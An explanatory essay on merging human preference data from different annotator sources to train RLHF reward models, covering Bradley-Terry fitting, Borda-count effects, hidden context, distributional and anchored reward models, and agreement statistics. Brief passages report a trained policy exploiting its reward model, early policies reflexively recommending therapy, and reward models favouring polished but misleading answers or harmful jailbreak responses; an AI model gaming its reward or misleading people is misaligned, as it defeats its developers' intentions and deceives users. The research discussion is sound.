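# Pooling preference data from annotators with different scales and standards

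## How human judgements train a reward model, and how sources differ

A reward model gives a response to a prompt a numerical score meant to predict human preference. Developers train reward models because people find it hard to write down what makes an answer good, but much easier to say which of two answers is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual three-step procedure, known as RLHF. A developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collects human preference data and fits a reward model to it, and finally adjusts the language model by reinforcement learning so that its responses earn higher scores.

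Preference data often come from several sources, where a source is a set of labels produced by one annotator population under one set of instructions. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, was trained on 82,000 preference pairs from two public datasets and in-house data. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Preference 700K, the training set of two strong open reward models, combines eight sources. Pooling sources gives a reward model more examples, but how the sources differ determines whether pooling brings the model closer to the target preferences, which are the judgements its designers intend it to predict.

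### From a label to a score

In one example prompt, a user with a cat has just got a dog and asks how to introduce the two. The prompt comes from the instructions that Anthropic's annotators received for the dataset described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Response A advises a slow, controlled introduction and a safe space for each animal. Response B advises feeding them side by side at every meal, citing invented statistics. The annotator picks A, which adds one preference pair to the dataset: the prompt x, the two responses, and a label recording that the annotator preferred A.

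The reward model reads the prompt followed by A and produces a number, r(x, A). It then does the same for B. The Bradley-Terry model turns the two numbers into a probability by assuming that the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of their difference in score:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

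loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

If the model starts with equal scores, it predicts a 0.5 probability that the annotator prefers A, and the loss is 0.69. A training step pushes A's score up and B's down, and the size of the push equals the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. Once A leads by 2 points, the prediction is 0.88, the loss is 0.13 and the push is small. If the annotator had picked B at those same scores, the loss would have been 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

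It takes many labels together to estimate how much better A is than B. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that minimising this loss amounts to matching the model's predicted win probabilities to the win rates in the data. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In practice, most pairs get only one label, so the network has to infer their win rates from similar pairs.

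*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each response has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. The formula then gives the probability that an annotator drawn at random from some population will prefer one response to the other. If the annotators come from a different population, the correct reward gap between the same two responses may change.

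Add 5 to the scores of both A and B, and every prediction stays the same. This holds for any amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, since

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Comparisons within a prompt therefore determine the reward model's scores only up to a constant. A score of 3 for the advice on pets and 1 for an answer about tax law does not mean the first answer is better. Because absolute scores have no meaning, Bai and colleagues subtract each reward model's mean score on a held-out dataset before comparing two models. The unknown constant does little harm in the RLHF step, where responses to one prompt are compared only with each other. The data do determine the size of the gaps between scores, because doubling every gap would change the predicted probabilities.

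### Ratings instead of comparisons

Some annotators rate each response separately, for example giving A 4 out of 5 and B 2. Reward models usually learn from ratings by regression, minimising the squared error (r(x, y) − g(x, y))², where r is the model's score for response y to prompt x and g is the annotator's rating. This fits the absolute value of each rating as well as the difference between ratings, so scores are comparable across prompts, provided that a 4 means the same thing for every prompt and annotator.

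The two methods are closely related when the ratings form a single consistent set. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error on individual ratings also lowers an upper bound on the error in ordering pairs. This holds because the error in the predicted gap between two scores cannot exceed the sum of the errors in those scores.

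Ratings from different annotators can hide which response is better. Suppose a strict annotator would give response A a 3 and response B a 1, while a lenient one would give them a 5 and a 3. Both prefer A. But if the strict annotator rates only A and the lenient one rates only B, both responses get a 3, and a reward model trained by regression on these ratings learns that they are equally good. An annotator's severity is a tendency to give lower or higher ratings than others to the same item. It cancels in the difference between two responses when the same person judges both, but ratings from different people need to be corrected for it.

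### Four ways in which labels differ

The strict and lenient annotators hold the same opinion but express it in different numbers. Comparisons hide most of this difference, though some can still affect the data. Annotators using Anthropic's interface marked the strength of each preference, and Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison at the weakest setting, then counted the rest equally. An annotator who habitually marks preferences as slight would thus contribute fewer pairs than one who has the same views but marks them as stronger.

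Reliability is how closely an annotator's labels follow the score differences that the model assumes. Sun and colleagues express it as a coefficient β on the score gap between two responses, so that the chance of picking the truly better response is σ(β × gap). At β = 0 the annotator picks at random. With a true gap of 1, a careful annotator with β = 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and a hurried one with β = 0.4 picks it 60% of the time. Enough hurried labels will recover the right order, but a reward model fitted only to them will learn a gap one-fifth the size of the gap learned from the careful labels alone.

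A careful annotator can also choose B because of the standard, which is the rubric or instruction that defines what counts as better. One rubric might put factual accuracy first, which favours A. Another might prioritise the answer that is easiest to act on, which favours B because feeding both animals together is simpler than managing a gradual introduction. Collecting more labels under the second rubric only makes the reversal more certain.

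Annotators also differ in taste or values. Lambert gives the example of two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One is blunt (practise, sleep, stop overthinking it) and the other is warm and reassuring. Conscientious annotators could well disagree about which is more helpful without either side being mistaken. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that standard reward modelling treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. Where people hold different values, fitting one score to all of them aggregates their preferences and sets a trade-off between those values, whether or not anybody chose it.

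Random error averages out as labels accumulate, but the other differences do not, and it is hard to distinguish them using only the labels. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies annotators who weigh the responses only in part and otherwise fall back on a default, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. If the default ranks responses consistently, Bradley-Terry scores can represent it perfectly. The fitted reward then includes the default, and it reverses a pair whenever the default favours the worse response strongly enough to outweigh the difference that the annotator did attend to. A good fit to a source's labels is therefore not evidence that the source follows the intended standard.

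### Labels and content arrive together

Sources usually differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, as well as in their labels. In the mixture behind *Nemotron-Cascade*, one public dataset spans general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts. For the in-house pairs, the developers had the stronger of two language models write the bad response and the weaker one write the good response. One method was to give the stronger model a slightly off-topic prompt. Some sources also reuse old prompts with new labels. For *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), researchers took prompts from existing preference datasets, added a third response from a recent model and had new annotators rank all three.

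Differences in the responses being compared can look like differences between annotators. Sun and colleagues calculate that, if response quality is normally distributed, the share of correct labels rises from about 67% to 84% as the product of β² and the variance in quality goes from 1 to 10. Either better annotators, who have a higher β, or more varied responses would produce that rise. A source whose responses are nearly equal in quality can therefore appear to have careless annotators.

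The responses chosen for comparison also affect what a reward model learns. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses were sampled for comparison. Two laboratories using the same annotators and rubric could therefore train different reward models if they sampled different responses.

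### The standing example: HH-RLHF

Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, known as HH-RLHF, contains nearly all of these differences. Bai and colleagues collected it from crowdworkers who chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task (also called red-teaming), they tried to provoke harmful output and picked the *more harmful* response, which counts as the worse one in training. The main "static" collection has about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. A later round added 22,000 more, all for helpfulness.

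The workers also fell into two groups. Around 30 selected people, half from the freelancing site Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, received the high-priority tasks. A more casual group from Mechanical Turk did mainly red-teaming. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not filter anyone by agreement.

A reward model trained on only one half of the data does significantly worse than chance on the other half. Chance is about 50%, so the model prefers the response that workers rejected more often than the one they chose. Such a conflict is plausible, because a full answer to a request for help with a bank robbery looks helpful but is harmful, while a flat refusal is harmless but useless. Yet the written instructions overlap more than the result suggests, since under the detailed guidance for the helpfulness task, the assistant should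 politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. The two halves also share few prompts of the same kind, and partly different people labelled them, so the below-chance score is not enough to determine how much of the conflict comes from the instructions and how much from the prompts or the workers.

Merging the halves takes almost no effort because, in the files that Anthropic released, every line of either half holds one "chosen" and one "rejected" text. The pair does not record who labelled it or which question that person was answering. This information is hidden context, meaning that it affects the label but the reward model never receives it. The effect of merging on the learned score depends largely on how much of that context the model can infer from the text.

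### Fidelity to target preferences

Fidelity to target preferences has two parts: how well the reward model predicts held-out comparisons judged by the target population under the target standard, and how a language model behaves after training on the reward.

Evaluating a reward model's predictions requires two measures. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Log loss is the average Bradley-Terry loss over the same pairs, and it also reflects the model's confidence. A wrong prediction made with 55% confidence has a loss of 0.80, while one made with 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6. Disagreement within the target population limits how well any model can do on either measure. Where the population splits 70 to 30, the best possible accuracy is 70% and the best possible log loss is 0.61.

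To choose the best of several finished responses, a reward model only needs to rank them correctly, even if its probabilities are off, which is why Sun and colleagues argue that order matters most. But reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores. In the standard formulation that Halpern and colleagues describe, the ideal trained policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(k × score) and rescales, where k sets how strongly training favours high scores. At k = 10, a spurious gap of 0.3 makes one response about twenty times likelier relative to the other. Sources of unequal reliability can distort these gaps without changing the order, so log loss is worth measuring alongside accuracy.

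A reward model that predicts human judgements well can still produce a policy that behaves badly. Some of Anthropic's early policies scored very well on harmlessness but recommended therapy at any sign of distress. Crowdworkers judged later policies to be better, but by less than the reward model had predicted, partly because the policies' conversations no longer resembled the data.

Accuracy on a random held-out slice of the pooled data weights each source by its size. Suppose a test set has the proportions of the static HH-RLHF data, and one model gets 75% on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness while another gets 70% on both. The first scores higher overall, 70.3% to 70.0%, even if the designers care most about harmful requests. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, avoid this by training and testing on data from different sources.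 They train on some 155,000 comparisons by users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In one experiment, they measure loss on 6,796 separate pairs from mathematics, science and coding, labelled by qualified annotators or by automatic checks of the right answer.

Even after reweighting, the pooled test set would still reward the model for reproducing its sources' mistakes. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work, and a reward model that learned to score such responses highly would be more accurate on their held-out labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so a model that predicted every crowdworker label perfectly would match the researchers on only about 63% of pairs. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, perhaps because fitting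 many labels averages out individual slips. On a separate set of comparisons that the researchers had built earlier, it reached 86% accuracy. Its few confident errors there all involved honesty, with the model scoring a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance.

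## What one reward model learns from a mixture of sources

Suppose a laboratory merges labels from two rubrics without recording which rubric applied to which pair. A reward model trained on the merged labels still gives each response a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents.

In one model of pooled preferences, each response has a utility u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context behind the label. The annotator picks whichever response has the higher utility under the z that applies at that moment, or either with equal probability if they tie. The reward model's input includes the responses but not z, so the most it can learn about a pair is p(a, b), the share of labels across all contexts in which annotators chose a over b.

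In a pooled dataset, z includes the source of each label and anything else that affects the annotator's choice, such as the day of the week or a random slip. If two sources label the same pairs and one supplies 55% of the labels, that source gets 55% of the weight in every p(a, b).

### The Borda theorem

The Borda count of a response is the chance that an annotator picks it over another candidate response to the same prompt, averaged over the other candidates. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who advocated an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century, in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with Bradley-Terry scores one response above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count.

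The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random from the candidates, and a model that can give any response any score without affecting the other responses' scores. The researchers also add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best solution exists even when one response wins every comparison.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that leaves out the penalty. Consider how the training loss changes as the score r(a) moves. Each rival c contributes the difference between the predicted and actual win rates, σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c). At the lowest loss these contributions cancel, so

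sum over c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c of p(a, c).

Every response's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual average win rate. Including the comparison of a with itself adds ½ to both sides, and the left side becomes f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all candidates c. This function is the same for every response and increases with t, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

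For example, suppose labels from two sources are pooled, and a risky question has three candidate answers: x answers in full, y gives a cautious partial answer, and z refuses. One source supplies 55% of the labels, rewards helpfulness, and ranks the answers x, y, z. The other supplies the remaining 45%, rewards caution but penalizes needless refusals, and ranks them y, z, x.

| Answer | Preferred to x | Preferred to y | Preferred to z | Average win rate |
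|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (full) | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| y (cautious) | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| z (refusal) | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 |

The cautious answer y gets the highest score, although a majority prefers x to y. The fitted scores put y ahead of x by 0.53 and x ahead of z by 0.99. The model therefore predicts that annotators will choose y over x 63% of the time, when the true figure is 45%. No set of three scores can reproduce all three win rates, and because y always beats z, the fit raises y's score, which is also used to compare y with x.

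Without z, only the comparison between x and y remains, and x leads by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The annotators' opinions of x and y have not changed, so the choice of responses shown to them changed the result.

Halpern and colleagues prove a version of the theorem in which some responses can appear more often than others. In this example, y wins once refusals make up more than a tenth of the sampled responses, so the full answer wins only if the language model that wrote the responses rarely refuses. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* reaches a similar conclusion about annotators who read some pairs more closely than others. The fitted scores depend as much on which responses are compared, and how often, as on the underlying values.

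The result also depends on each source's share of the labels. If all three answers are sampled equally, x wins only if the source that favours it supplies more than two-thirds of the labels. In a plain merger, the shares are the relative sizes of the datasets.

Real preference data are much sparser than the theorem assumes. Most pairs have only one label, so different sources rarely label the same pair, and their labels mix only because the network treats similar prompts and responses alike. The theorem is best read as a prediction for regions of the data where the sources overlap and the text doesn't indicate which standard applied.

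### Average utility needs ratings

If annotators rate responses, regression gives each response its mean rating, which is its average utility over the hidden contexts. Unlike a win rate, this average reflects how much each person gains or loses. For example, suppose adding some information to an answer lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. The mean change is −0.8 + 2 = +1.2, so regression gives the answer a higher score with the information, even though the version without it wins 80% of comparisons.

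Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot with mostly well-off users. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on their comparisons learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grants. A chatbot trained with it then mentions them less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

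They also simulated the difference, using numbers between 0 and 1 as the responses. Below 0.8, a response's utility is simply its number. Above 0.8, its utility is equally likely to be twice its number or zero, so the average is still its number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which falls from about 0.9 just below the threshold to 0.45 just above it. Bradley-Terry training therefore gave the divisive responses above the threshold lower scores than those just below it, although the divisive responses had the highest average utility.

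Average utility and Borda count can rank responses differently even when a majority agrees with the average-utility order on every pair. In an example from the same paper, response a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and c is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers a to b, a to c, and b to c. But Borda count ranks b first, with an average win rate of 0.65 against 0.60 for a, because 90% of people prefer b to c and only 60% prefer a to c.

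Comparisons do not contain enough information to determine which response is better on average, so a better algorithm would not solve the problem. If half of a population gains 3 from switching from response a to response b and the other half loses 1, the switch is worth +1 on average. If half gains 1 and the other half loses 3, it is worth −1 on average. Both populations split 50–50 between the responses, so any algorithm must give the same answer for both and will be wrong about at least one. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the error in the learned rewards can be arbitrarily large with only two annotators, even if each follows a Bradley-Terry model.

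Comparisons do recover the right order in one important case. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count and average utility rank responses identically if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to each response's utility, and if small differences in utility can affect the choice. Careless slips may nearly meet the noise condition, but two rubrics that disagree about refusals don't, because switching to the rubric that favors refusals raises their utility and lowers that of full answers.

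Regression has an advantage only when the ratings share a common scale. A response's Borda count equals its percentile among all responses in each hidden context, averaged over contexts. Percentiles discard strength of preference, but they are unaffected by the rating units, which do affect a mean. If the 20% who benefit from the extra information use a narrow part of the rating scale, so that their gain of 10 is recorded as 3, the measured average becomes −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, and regression leads to the same choice as the comparisons. In the same way, a source whose annotators use the whole scale outweighs one whose annotators stay near the middle.

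Even with perfect ratings, designers may not want average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving more weight to extreme preferences helps the low-income students but could be dangerous if a model caters to whoever feels most strongly.

### Detecting hidden context with a distribution of scores

A single score cannot distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the annotators love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of utilities for each response. One version outputs the mean μ and standard deviation s of a normal distribution. Another spreads probability over ten evenly spaced utility levels. Training maximises the probability that a random draw from the preferred response's distribution exceeds a draw from the rejected one's. For the normal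 version, this probability is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The spread represents disagreement between contexts, so it need not shrink as data accumulate. The formula does simplify matters by treating the two draws as independent, when in reality one annotator applies one rubric to both responses.

The spreads yield a test for hidden context, borrowed from the r² of ordinary regression:

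r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of the variances).

A value near 1 means that the visible text accounts for nearly all the variation in utility. Lower values suggest that something outside the text affects the labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the test on HH-RLHF after GPT-3.5 had relabelled a random half of the data under the opposite objective, so that prompts no longer revealed which objective applied. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. With the ten-level version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture without any information about the objectives, but their r² values differ too much on the same data for any fixed threshold to work. The drop in r² from the separate sources to the mixture is more informative, but a developer can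 measure it only if the sources are still separable.

The predicted spread can also change which response the model prefers. The researchers took jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and paired a safe response to each with a harmful one. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and measured its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. In the table, "cautious" scoring uses the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution instead of the mean.

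| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten-level, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-level, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

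One prompt asks for an encyclopaedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The standard model trained on both kinds of label scores the article above a refusal. The version that predicts a normal distribution of scores also gives the article a higher mean, but with a much wider spread, because the article rates differently on the two objectives. Cautious scoring therefore ranks the refusal higher.

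The improvement comes from the cautious scoring, since both distributional models prefer harmful responses more often than the standard model does when they are scored by their means. Even with cautious scoring, the best distributional model prefers harmful responses more than three times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness. Cautious scoring also penalises any response the sources disagree about, whether or not it is harmful. This suits designers who want every source to have something like a veto, but works against them if one source is mistaken.

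### Why a variance needs anchors

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot determine the means and standard deviations of the normal version. Adding the same constant to every mean leaves all predicted probabilities unchanged, as it does for Bradley-Terry scores. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number also leaves them unchanged. A Bradley-Terry model avoids this scaling problem because its noise has a fixed size.

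The ambiguity is worse when each prompt has only two responses. Their win rate then determines only the difference in means divided by the combined spread, so the network can only guess from other prompts which response is the contested one. This also weakens the r² test, because rescaling the means and spreads separately for each prompt would change r² without changing any prediction.

The remedy is to judge each response against two fixed quality thresholds as well as against its rival, much like sorting responses into poor, acceptable and good. Fang and colleagues call these judgements anchor labels. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response clears the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time. For a normal distribution, 50% above 1 means the mean is 1, and 84% above 0 means 0 is one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is also 1. In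 general, two thresholds give two equations for two unknowns, and Fang and colleagues prove that the equations always have a unique solution.

Existing preference datasets rarely include such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them. They scored every response with either a Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models used as a judge, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. They then trained on both the anchor labels and the comparisons, using the share of annotators who preferred each response rather than just the majority's choice. Three of their four datasets had split votes from human annotators, and in the fourth, the votes came from ten reward models.

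On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the MultiPref dataset got 71.7% of pairs right with the Bradley-Terry loss and 73.2% with means and variances but no anchors. With anchors it got between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on which model supplied them. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 gained less from anchors, scoring 87.1% with Bradley-Terry and 87.6% to 88.8% with anchors. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, one of the anchored models trained on MultiPref scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% for Bradley-Terry.

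Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a small language model by reinforcement learning, and had a separate reward model judge the results. The policy trained with unanchored variances soon deteriorated as it learned to exploit its reward model, while policies trained with anchored variances remained stable. Subtracting a penalty for high variance improved the anchored model's choices when it picked the best of up to 64 responses. Because the judge was itself a reward model, these results do not show that people would prefer the outputs.

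It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from solving the identification problem. The outside models that supplied the anchors are strong reward models. The Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, and some of its knowledge must pass to the model trained on its labels. Copying may not explain the whole gain, since a model trained on HelpSteer3 with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 83.8%, more than the 81.7% that DeepSeek-V4-Flash achieved alone. But none of the baselines received the outside labels, and a Bradley-Terry model trained with the same extra information would have been a fairer comparison.

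Anchors from one judge also bring that judge's standard into the pooled data. The DeepSeek judges' overall score weighted instruction following and factual correctness at 25% each, and safety at only 10%. Designers who want safety to count for more would need anchors that reflect their own priorities.

### Objections to Borda and the replies

Treating annotators as voters makes two centuries of work on elections relevant, though *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that differences between elections and RLHF affect how well familiar results carry over. Halpern and colleagues stress two such differences. A reward model has to score responses that nobody voted on, and the behaviour of the language model trained on those scores matters more than the scores themselves.

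Critics often complain that Borda can reject a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the faults that reward modelling inherits. In the example above, x is the Condorcet winner but loses under Borda. Defenders usually answer that Borda rewards broad acceptability. In the example, no source ranks y last, while 45% of the labels put x last. Critics reply that the same tendency favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

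Developers can avoid this outcome and still use Bradley-Terry training if they have several annotators label each pair and train only on the majority's choice. The fitted scores then rank responses by the number of majority contests they win, as Halpern and colleagues explain. In the example, x wins two contests, y one and z none. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result, that RLHF respects majorities when each comparison has a single labeller. That result may offer little protection in a pooled dataset. If many similar pairs each have one label from a random source, a network that generalises across them again learns from something close to the original proportions.

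Sometimes there is no majority winner. If three equally large sources rank three answers in the orders xyz, yzx and zxy, each answer loses to another by two to one, forming a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such a cycle must exist whenever no answer beats all the others. A Bradley-Terry model gives the three answers equal scores, so the scores don't show the conflict.

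*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes choosing a maximal lottery instead, which is a probability distribution over responses whose draws are preferred at least half the time to draws from any other distribution. In the cycle, it gives each answer a one-third chance, and if there is a Condorcet winner, it always picks that response. Maximal lotteries also have better worst-case guarantees. Halpern and colleagues study the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility each method delivers, when annotators follow Bradley-Terry models and choose more consistently as a parameter η grows. For large η, the worst-case ratio is at least about η for the Borda winner and at most about η/2 for a maximal lottery. No method that uses one comparison per annotator can improve on η/2.

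Another option is to train a model to predict pairwise win rates and choose the voting rule afterwards. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda is the only rule awarding points by rank that can be computed from these rates alone. Other kinds of rules can also be computed from them, including counting how many majority contests each response wins.

Borda also rewards strategic voting. If the 55% source in the example falsely ranked the refusal z above y, the average win rates would become 0.55 for x, 0.45 for y and 0.50 for z, and its favourite, x, would win. Paid annotators following a rubric probably have little reason to do this, but members of the public might if their votes shape a chatbot they use.

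All these rules count every source's labels as legitimate votes. That is reasonable if the designers want to balance two rubrics or represent two populations. But if one source followed an outdated rubric, its labels should not count as votes, and a fairer voting rule would not bring the reward model closer to the target preferences.

#### Unanimous preferences

When scores are unrestricted and everyone prefers one response to another, Borda at least scores the preferred response higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that this guarantee can fail when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that it can also fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, so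 a response could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward.

The failure arises because all comparisons share the same parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy illustrate it with a single annotator, two features and a limit on the total size of the weights. If one pair differs greatly on the first feature and another pair differs only slightly on both, the fitted model puts nearly all its weight on the first feature and can rank the close pair in the wrong order. Disagreement between annotators has a similar effect, because large score gaps increase the loss on labels that contradict them.

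These existence proofs rely on carefully placed responses, so they do not show how often large reward models make such errors. Hollender and Kraiczy also offer a remedy, which is to compare responses whose differences are equally large and spread evenly in every direction. Under suitable assumptions, a learned reward that is a weighted sum then respects unanimous preferences, though it can still violate majority preferences. Merging sources could make the comparisons more or less even, depending on whether the new source covers differences that the old one lacked.

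#### Near-duplicate responses

Borda is sensitive to clones, which are responses that say almost the same thing. If the shares in the earlier example change to 70% and 30%, the full answer x wins with an average win rate of 0.70, compared with 0.65 for y. Adding a second refusal, worded slightly differently, gives the reward model no new information about what anyone wants, but it makes y the winner. The average win rate of x stays at 0.70, while that of y rises to 0.77 because y beats both refusals every time.

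Language models often produce clones (near-duplicate responses) because they tend to give the same few answers in different words. Merging datasets can add more clones if several of them contain responses from the same model. Exact copies are easy to remove, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard Bradley-Terry training is not robust to approximate clones, because adding a response arbitrarily close to an existing one can substantially change the learned scores. They instead weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies nearer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In one illustration, three responses sit at corners of a square, one with a weight of 0.375. A near-copy placed beside that response takes most of its weight, leaving it with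 0.025, while the other two weights barely change. They prove that this weighted version is robust if annotators' rewards vary smoothly across the space.

A test of the weighted version used a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but art the highest after clones were added. With the weighted version, the rewards for all three topics changed little when the clones were added.

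The experiment shows that clones can change a learned reward, but Procaccia and colleagues chose a case where responses fall into unusually distinct groups, and they make no claim about how common the problem is. The weights also depend on how the designers measure distance between responses. A general-purpose text embedding might place two answers to a medical question very close together when they differ only in the dose, and a reward model that treated them as interchangeable would miss the most important detail.

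## Testing whether two sources agree before merging them

A developer who has kept two sources separate can check for conflicts before merging them. They can have both groups of annotators label the same items and measure how often the groups agree, or train a reward model on each source and test it on the other. The first method gives a clearer answer but requires new labels, while the second needs only the existing datasets.

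### Agreement on shared items

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label, and some of it is luck. If two annotators each flag a random 5% of responses as harmful, they agree on 90.5% of responses (0.95² + 0.05²) without sharing any idea of harm. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their own proportions of each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, so the two random flaggers get 0. Kappa is undefined when both annotators give every item the same label, because chance agreement is then 100%. This happened with *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chatbot should act on a user's stored preferences, where two annotators marked all 400 preferences as still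 valid. Their perfect agreement is no evidence that they would agree on which preferences were no longer valid.

For preference pairs shown in random order, each side wins about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (2 × agreement) − 1. Weighted kappa suits graded labels because it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and can handle more than two annotators.

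A kappa between two populations is hard to interpret without the kappa inside each. Consider two cases, both with random errors that are independent of each other:

| | Careless annotators, one standard | Careful annotators, two standards |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's error rate | 20% | 5% |
| Pairs on which the standards conflict | 0% | 28% |
| Agreement within each population | 68% (κ = 0.36) | 90.5% (κ = 0.81) |
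| Agreement between populations | 68% (κ = 0.36) | 68% (κ = 0.36) |

The populations agree with each other equally often in both cases, but only the careful annotators agree much more with their own colleagues. Dividing by the internal figures removes the effect of random error:

κ(between) / √(κ(within A) × κ(within B)).

The ratio is 1 in the careless case and 0.44 in the careful one. If error rates are constant and labels are balanced, the ratio equals 1 − 2d, where d is the share of pairs on which the standards conflict. A ratio of 0.44 gives d = 0.28, which matches the table. Psychologists use the same division to correct correlations for unreliable measurements.

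Real data rarely meet those assumptions exactly, but the comparison is still useful. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.47 between individual crowd workers who labelled TikTok material for hate speech. An independent expert relabelled 120 of the items and had an average kappa of 0.65 with those workers. If the expert never erred and shared the crowd's standard, the formula would predict √0.47, or 0.69. The observed value is close to that, so the workers' disagreements look mostly like random error. The expert also matched the workers' majority label on 88.3% of items.

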